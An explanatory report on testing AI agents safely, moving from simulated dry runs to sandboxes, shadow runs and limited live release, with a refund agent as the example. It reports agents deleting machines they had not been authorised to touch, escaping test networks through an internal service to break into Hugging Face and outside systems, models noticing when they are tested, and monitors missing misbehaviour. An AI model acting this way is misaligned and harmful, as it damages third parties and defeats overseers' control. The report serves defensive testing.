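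The shop could dry-run its current refund agent on last month's cases and compare the recorded calls with what the agent did in production. If the agent refunded the wrong item in 0.5% of real cases but only 0.2% of simulated ones, the simulated tools or customers probably make the work too easy. The shop should fix the simulation before it trusts a forecast for the new agent.

### A tool simulator for coding agents

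To test whether the approach could extend to agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of work that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had done for OpenAI's own staff. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls that change files or contact other systems. If an unreleased model made those calls on real systems, it could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, so a language model simulated the tools' responses.

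The simulator had four aids, each of which has an equivalent for the refund agent:

| Aid | What it adds | Equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | The same call can get the same result, including a temporary failure. | The tool responses in the old case's log |
| The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container | The simulator can run commands that need no network and see what happens. | A copy of the order database from that day |
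| A database of past calls and responses | The simulator can see what a tool's replies usually look like. | Past replies from the payment provider |
| Read-only access to online services | The simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned. | Lookups in the live order system |

The researchers then tested how realistic the results looked. A judge, also a language model, saw the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the aids and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, which is about the same as guessing. Each aid helped on its own, and combining them helped more.

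Most simulators would probably get a much worse result, because few have so much information about the original task. The judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked mistakes typical of that model. The original run also helps the simulator less when the new model takes a different route, which is when a forecast would be most useful. A simulated response that looks real can still have a wrong detail that changes the agent's next call.

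The forecasting results come from chat conversations, while the realism test comes from coding agents. Together they make it plausible that a dry run with simulated tools could predict how often an agent misbehaves, but they don't demonstrate it.

### Later evidence from agents

OpenAI has since tested this on agents. It ran GPT-5.4 on the model's own past coding tasks with simulated tools, and reported that the rates of misbehaviour were "just about" within the error bars of the real ones. This tested the simulated environment but did not forecast the model's behaviour, since the model had already done the tasks.

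OpenAI came closer to a real test with GPT-5.6 Sol. It simulated the model on internal coding tasks and counted severe actions, which it defined as those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the model's real work for its staff, it saw increases "of similar magnitude". In one case, a user had authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it chose three others and ran a destructive clean-up on those.

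That is encouraging, but a similar magnitude is only a loose match. Some of the test cases also came from work by an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on the old model's tasks. A judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42% of the time, a slightly worse result than in the original study, although both the model and the judge were different.

OpenAI ran its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe actions in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%), a fall of 53%. If the flags are independent, and allowing only for random variation, the true fall is plausibly between about 30% and 69%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

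At the same rates, a test of 500 runs would have no severe actions 73% of the time for Astra and 51% of the time for Sol. The shop's 500 logs are therefore too few to tell two such agents apart.

Flags may have fallen more than bad actions did. The monitor relied on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, so some of the apparent improvement could come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer recognises. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for outside users, who bring different tasks.

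### Could the models tell that it was a simulation?

Real conversations should contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 by giving a separate copy of the model complete records and asking it to classify each as real use or a test.

The copy classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, often because a user was trying out the model or asking for help with homework. The figure was 5.1% for simulated conversations, according to OpenAI, and at least 98.9% for traditional evaluations. The model usually recognised the evaluations by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named solution.py.

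The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about a test while doing the task:

- It mentioned an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in two groups of traditional alignment tests.
- It thought about how someone might grade or monitor it in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of runs in those tests.

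On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

The results for agents are less clear. OpenAI reports that in the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Part of the gap may reflect differences between models, since the original runs came from several. The models may also have noticed signs that the tools were simulated. In the same document, OpenAI also reports that reasoning about grading and monitoring was almost equally common in real and simulated work.

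When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. The overall comparison therefore does not depend on those tasks, though suspicion that the models did not voice could still affect it.

### Forecasts without private data

Outside researchers usually can't repeat this work with recent conversations because labs keep those private, as OpenAI notes. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 from users who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had three newer models each write the final response in 100,000 of these conversations.

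The forecasts were less accurate than those from recent private data, off by a factor of 2.44 on average compared with 1.75, but they were still useful. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error for dishonesty and similar behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

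A shop launching its first refund agent is in a similar position because it has no earlier agent's conversations to replay. It could use old conversations between customers and staff, which would show what customers ask for, but conversations with an agent might go differently. WildChat would be a poor substitute because it is general chat, and the researchers say that public data would need separate validation for agents.

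### Rare failures and new tools

Even with large samples, OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one example, because a reviewer has to notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would appear 20 times on average, with about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in those conversations. The method would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the team worked this out only afterwards, and for a single, fairly common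 behaviour.

The monitor in OpenAI's coding tests had more trouble with unfamiliar misbehaviour. OpenAI tested an earlier version of the monitor, used for GPT-5.5, on 21 real records that people had labelled as severe. It rated them severe 97.6% of the time. But when the researchers removed the description of the relevant kind of misbehaviour from its instructions, it rated fewer than half of the severe cases as severe. It still gave 95% of them at least the next rating down, so a reviewer who reads only the most severe flags could miss a new kind of misbehaviour.

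For rare failures that a tester can anticipate, Williams and colleagues suggest testing more of the risky cases and then correcting for their true share. Suppose refunds above $50 make up 2% of the shop's work. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 20 of them. The tester could instead run 500 large refunds and 500 ordinary ones. If the agent skips the approval step in 10 of the 500 large refunds, or 2%, the rate across all the shop's work is:

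0.02 × 2% = 0.04%

That is four in every 10,000 cases. A random sample of 1,000 would have missed the fault about two times in three.

This correction works only if the old data contains the risky cases. Suppose the new refund agent also has a tool that cancels deliveries. Customers stopped asking the old agent for cancellations once they learned it couldn't make them, so past conversations contain few such requests. The replay might show the new agent cancelling the kettle delivery by mistake when a customer complains about the mug. It can't show how often customers will ask for cancellations once the tool exists, or what they will ask for next. The shop has to write those cases itself, and it can't use the failure rate on them as a forecast until it knows how common they are.

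## How do dry runs compare with trials in which the tools really run?

A dry run shows what an agent decides to do, but a developer has to let the tools run to see what those decisions lead to. Running them costs more and can do harm, so developers use several kinds of test, which execute different amounts of the real system:

| Test | What executes | What it can reveal | Possible harm | Cost | Repeatability |
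|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record-only dry run:** each call gets a placeholder or no reply | Nothing | The agent's first call and its arguments | None, if the wrapper catches every call | Very low | High, apart from the agent's own variation |
| **Simulated dry run:** each call gets a plausible result | Nothing, or only live reads | Decisions over a whole case, such as which item to refund | None, if the wrapper catches every call that changes something | Low to moderate, because someone has to build and check the simulator | High with a coded simulator, lower with a language model |
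| **Sandbox:** tools run in an isolated environment | The tools, on disposable data | Failed commands and the final state of the data | Serious, if the isolation fails | Moderate | High, if each run starts from the same saved copy |
| **Staging environment:** a working copy of the production system, with its own data and accounts | The company's own software and test versions of outside services | Missing permissions and later effects, such as a cancelled delivery | Real emails or payments, if the copy still holds live addresses or keys | High, because someone has to keep the copy up to date | Moderate, because outside services change |
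| **Shadow run:** a dry run on live incoming work, while people or the old system do the real job | Live reads only | How the agent handles current cases, and how often it disagrees with staff | Exposure of customer data and extra load on live systems | Moderate, because staff still do all the work | Low, because each case arrives only once |
| **Limited live release:** real use on a small share of cases, with a way to stop it | Everything | Real outcomes, including customers' reactions | Real, but limited by the number and size of the cases | High, because it needs close supervision | Very low |

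In a shadow run, the refund agent reads each new message and looks up the real order. The wrapper holds back the agent's refund and email while a colleague handles the customer. The shop can then compare the refund the agent proposed with the one the colleague paid. Either may be wrong, so someone has to look at each disagreement.

The agent should start as soon as a message arrives, because if it starts later, get_order may already show the colleague's refund. The agent also can't talk to the customer, so if its first step is to ask for the order number, the run ends there unless the colleague asks the same question.

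The shop needs both a shadow run, to test the agent on real customers without making real payments, and a staging environment, to test it with working payment software, usually on invented customers. A sandbox is less useful for the refund agent, which only calls other systems, than for a coding agent that runs commands on its own machine.

### Do agents behave worse in more realistic tests?

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 agent-safety benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* and concluded that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behaviour. Few of the benchmarks are very realistic. They counted 34 that use isolated environments, often with tools written for the test, and four that run tools in containers (sealed-off packages of software and files). One uses live systems, and one uses a language model to simulate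 the tools.

The main evidence is a comparison between ToolEmu, the early simulator based on GPT-4, and OpenAgentSafety, whose tools really run. The safest agent tested in ToolEmu failed in 23.9% of cases. In OpenAgentSafety, according to the review, agents acted unsafely in 50–86% of vulnerable tasks even when the user meant no harm.

This comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from realism. The two benchmarks used different tasks, models and graders, and the review took both figures from published papers without rerunning the tests. It also compared the result of ToolEmu's safest agent with a range of results from OpenAgentSafety.

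The percentages have different bases too. Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, tested seven models on 356 tasks, but counted only those in which the agent got far enough to face the danger. An agent that never managed to download a confidential file, for example, had no chance to leak it. Claude Sonnet 4, the safest model by this measure, acted unsafely in 49.1% of the tasks that counted. It fell short of the dangerous point in 39.7% of all tasks and reached it in the other 60.3%. Its unsafe rate over all tasks was therefore about 30%:

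0.603 × 49.1% ≈ 30%

That is much closer to ToolEmu's 23.9%. The remaining gap would be wider if ToolEmu's figure excluded the flagged failures that human reviewers found unrealistic, but different tasks and models could easily explain a gap of this size.

The calculation also shows that realism can make an agent look safer. Real websites and logins are hard for agents to use, so they often fail before doing any harm. The review calls this "security by incompetence" and warns that such agents may become more dangerous as they improve.

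The review's own experiment ran the same 12 models on two benchmarks that hide malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. Ten models never followed the instructions in InjecAgent, which the review classes as less realistic. In AgentDojo, which it classes as more realistic, the 12 models followed them in 40–100% of cases. However, the two benchmarks also use different attacks. Three leading models went from 0% to 100%. Such a large jump may indicate a scoring fault, although the review attributes the 100% scores to real vulnerability.

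Gurram's pilot was a better-matched comparison because it gave the same models the same tasks with simulated and real tools. It found little overall difference in how often agents invented results, which was the only behavior it measured. The evidence that realism by itself makes agents behave worse is therefore weak.

### What running the tools makes visible

There is better evidence that running the tools reveals harm that a review of the agent's record can miss. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model review the agent's reasoning and actions in each run, and had a program examine the files, databases and websites afterwards. In 6–15% of tasks, depending on the agent's model, the reviewing model judged the run safe but the program found actual harm, such as a leaked document. Many of these cases involved passwords and other credentials.

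A more careful reviewer could have caught some of this harm in a dry run, because the reader sometimes overlooked an unsafe detail in the record. The program also missed unsafe behaviour that the reader saw. For o3-mini, the reader found unsafe behaviour in 73% of the vulnerable tasks and the program in only 32%, partly because the program, like any end-state check, ignored failed attempts.

Realistic tests take a lot of work to set up. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks on 32 applications, such as an email server, an online shop and a course management system. About two-thirds of the tasks start with existing data. To fill a Gmail inbox with hundreds of realistic emails from different senders, the researchers would have needed hundreds of Google accounts, and they would have had to reset the inbox before every run. They used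 a mail program on their own machines instead, and replaced Shopify with WooCommerce, which they could also host themselves.

Once the environments were set up, testing one model on all 108 tasks took about 70 minutes, with ten tasks running at a time. The best model in 2025 completed 38.6% of the tasks. The tasks were hard for models of that time, but this result doesn't show whether simulated tools would have given a different score.

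A trial with real tools may also run on different software from what the agent will use in production. If a shop runs on Shopify, orders and refunds will work in a WooCommerce test, but the rules and error messages may differ from Shopify's. A simulator based on recordings of the shop's own system could be closer to production, even though none of its tools run.

### Tests that reached live systems

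In 2026, cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and their partners went wrong in different ways, and agents reached live systems belonging to outsiders.

Some dry runs have reached real systems because they were set up incorrectly. Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic and OpenAI, ran exercises in which agents had to find hidden information on a simulated network. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but they did. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed. OpenAI (2026) reports a similar incident at Irregular, in which one of its models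 attacked a real website that happened to have the same name as the fictional target.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, and another lab's models took the rest. AISI noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the incident within about an hour.

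In OpenAI's own tests, agents escaped from machines that had no direct internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the machines could reach an internal service for installing software, which was connected to the internet. The agents exploited flaws in this service to get online, shared what they had learned, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of them were working on tasks that may have been impossible. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

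These were extreme tests, with reduced safeguards and instructions to attack other systems. A refund agent has much less reason to try to escape its test environment. But wrong settings can cause harm even if the agent does what the tester wants. If the shop's staging environment still holds the live payment key, a correct $25 test refund will send $25 of real money.

#### Closing every route

A dry run removes this risk if the wrapper answers every call itself, because the agent then produces only text. This is why Anthropic could later reproduce similar behaviour with simulated tools without endangering anyone. But if any tool really runs, the agent may be able to reach a live system through it.

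Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a fourth tool, which runs short programs to add up prices. The wrapper blocks issue_refund but lets this tool run because it seems harmless. If the test machine has an internet connection and the payment key, a program the agent writes could contact the payment provider directly, and the call log would show only that the agent ran a program. As OpenAI's incident shows, a program can also reach outside systems indirectly, through another service the test machine is allowed to use. The tester therefore has to check what each running tool can reach, both directly and through other services.

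Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the settings of the test environment, without further layers of protection. It now asks partners who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the following:

- Block internet access by default, and check that the block works before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the environment under close supervision before the real tests begin.
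- Confirm that each task has a solution, because agents that are stuck look for other ways to finish.
- State the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run as it happens, and end it if the agent goes outside the limits.

The shop can easily copy the first of these. Before each series of tests, a developer can try to contact the live payment system from the test machine and confirm that the attempt fails. The advice on wording also makes sense for a refund agent. The instruction "do not refund more than $50 without approval" applies whether or not the payments are real. The claim "these payments are not real" may be false, and an agent that believes it has less reason to be careful.

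### Checking the effects before making them permanent

A program can take a middle course between a dry run and a live trial by letting the agent's actions take effect inside a boundary and checking the result before making the changes permanent.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that does this for a whole task at once:

1. Changes to files and other local data go into a temporary copy. The agent can read them back, but nobody else sees them.
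2. Emails, payments and other outside actions wait in an outbox.
3. The system checks all the changes and waiting actions together, along with the information that led to them.
4. If everything passes, the system makes the changes permanent and sends the waiting actions. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single call shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary in a chat. Each step is normal, but together they can leak the key. Similarly, a check of the refund agent's outbox could find that refunds of $45 and $40 for one order together exceed the $50 limit.

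The researchers tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Methods modelled on existing defences, such as permission rules and output filters, stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar risks.

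Cordon did not seem to interfere with ordinary work. The agent scored 90.0% on τ-bench with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within normal variation, and it completed every task in a second benchmark both with and without Cordon. On the risky tasks, the average time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when the tester approved every action that needed approval.

#### Comparing actual changes with approved ones

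Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, present EffectMatch, which compares the changes that someone approved (A) with the changes that the action actually made (E). There are three possible results:

- **Exact:** the record of changes is complete, and E = A.
- **Diverged:** the record is complete, but E ≠ A.
- **Indeterminate:** the system can't establish that the record is complete.

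With a suitable database, EffectMatch runs the action in a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database can still cancel. Suppose the shop's refund software also cancels the rest of an order:

```
approved:  order 1042: mug refunded
           payment ledger: new entry, $25

actual:    order 1042: mug refunded
           payment ledger: new entry, $25
           kettle: delivery cancelled
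```

EffectMatch would reject this result and undo all three changes. Someone reviewing a dry run would see only a correct call to issue_refund, unless the simulator reproduced the cancellation.

In the largest test, the researchers replayed 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks three times each. EffectMatch saved the right result in all 618 normal runs. When the researchers left out one of the changes, direct execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, while EffectMatch saved none. A simpler rule, which discarded a run whenever a tool reported an error, still saved 138 wrong results and discarded 21 correct ones in the normal runs.

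In this test, EffectMatch could compare against correct results from earlier runs, which a live system would not have. For 12 other tests on public tasks, the researchers worked out the approved changes in advance from the request, the starting data and the business rules. EffectMatch accepted all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones.

With live agents on six tasks, it saved the correct result in 51 of 54 runs. It also saved the correct result in the other three after the researchers fixed how it handled the end of a run.

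A company that uses EffectMatch has to state the approved changes for every live case. For broken items, the shop could use a rule that the approved changes are a refund of the item's price and one new ledger entry, with no others. Approved changes are much harder to state for an open-ended task such as "sort out this customer's complaint".

#### Actions that nobody can undo

Neither system can take back a payment or an email once it has left the company. Cordon can hold the action in its outbox and check it before release, but afterward it can only keep a record and help people repair the damage. EffectMatch can control the request to an outside service and then read the result. In a test on GitHub, it detected all 40 cases in which a title had changed unexpectedly and stopped the work that depended on them, but the titles remained changed.

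Holding a payment back can also hide the same problems that a dry run misses. While the $25 refund waits in the outbox, the payment provider has not received it, so the agent can't learn that the customer's card has expired. The shop should therefore release the payment first, and the email only after the provider confirms the refund.

Both systems also depend on detecting every change. EffectMatch's database version won't start if it finds a route that it can neither monitor nor block. Cordon rejects tools whose effects it can't identify, or records that they fall outside its protection. Neither system would catch a program that contacts the payment provider directly, and a dry run's wrapper would miss it too.

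### Taking the refund agent through the stages

Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a week and wants the agent to take over the simple ones. It could use these stages, with numbers that suit small refunds:

| Stage | Cases | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Record-only dry run | One call to each tool, which the tester sends by hand | The log contains all three calls, and no live system has received any of them. |
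| Simulated dry run | 500 different past cases and 100 requests above $50 | The agent makes no double refunds and no unapproved refunds above $50, and handles at least 98% of cases correctly. |
| Staging environment | 50 cases, including expired cards, lost replies and a colleague who refunds the same item | The provider's test account matches the expected payments in every case. |
| Shadow run | 300 new messages | The agent makes no double or unapproved refunds, and reviewers accept at least 98% of its decisions. |
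| Limited live release with approval | 50 refunds a week, each of which a colleague approves first | The colleague has approved 300 refunds in a row without a correction. |
| Limited live release without approval | 50 refunds a week of up to $50 each | The shop finds no wrong payments among 300 refunds, and then raises the number gradually. |

The record-only stage tests the wrapper more than the agent. The tester sends the calls by hand because an agent that receives only placeholders might never call issue_refund.

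Each live stage covers 300 refunds, which takes at least six weeks because the agent handles only 50 a week. If all 300 are correct, the failure rate for similar cases is probably below 1%. The shop could finish sooner by giving the agent more refunds each week, but a fault would then cost more before anyone noticed it.

#### When to stop

The shop should decide in advance what will stop the agent, so that the person on call doesn't have to judge alone whether an odd event is serious enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious agent activity on June 27, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. The agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks later. Stopping on June 27 might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI discovered a security problem in early July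 and rebuilt the affected service, but the agents found a new way out once testing resumed.

For the refund agent, any of these could trigger a stop:

- The agent refunds the same item twice.
- It refunds more than $50 on one order without approval, counting all payments on that order.
- The payment provider's records show a refund that is missing from the call log.
- It makes three or more wrong refunds in a week.

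The last rule allows for occasional small mistakes. With 50 refunds a week, it would stop an agent with a 1% error rate in about one week out of 70, and an agent with a 5% error rate in almost half of all weeks.

Stopping the agent should mean withdrawing its access to the payment system, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent follows it. A program can do this immediately and pass the open cases to staff, who then need to check for payments in progress so that they don't refund a customer twice. The agent should stay off until someone has found the cause of the problem and repeated the stage that should have caught it.

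#### When to test again

The results apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and cases. If the shop changes any of these, it should return to the earliest stage that the change affects:

| Change | Where to start again |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same one | Simulated dry run |
| New instructions, such as a higher refund limit | Simulated dry run |
| A new tool | Record-only dry run, to check that the wrapper catches its calls |
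| A new description of an existing tool | Simulated dry run |
| New permissions for the agent's account | Staging environment |
| A new payment provider, or new error messages from the current one | Simulated dry run, after an update to the simulator |
| A new kind of case, such as messages in another language | Simulated dry run with cases of that kind |

A new tool description belongs on the list even if the tool stays the same, because the wording can change when the agent calls the tool and which arguments it gives.

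Some things change without the shop doing anything. A model provider may update a model without changing its name, or customers may start sending photos of broken items instead of describing them. The shop can request a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and record the versions of the model, instructions and tools in every log. It can also run the same 50 simulated cases every week and investigate any change in the results.
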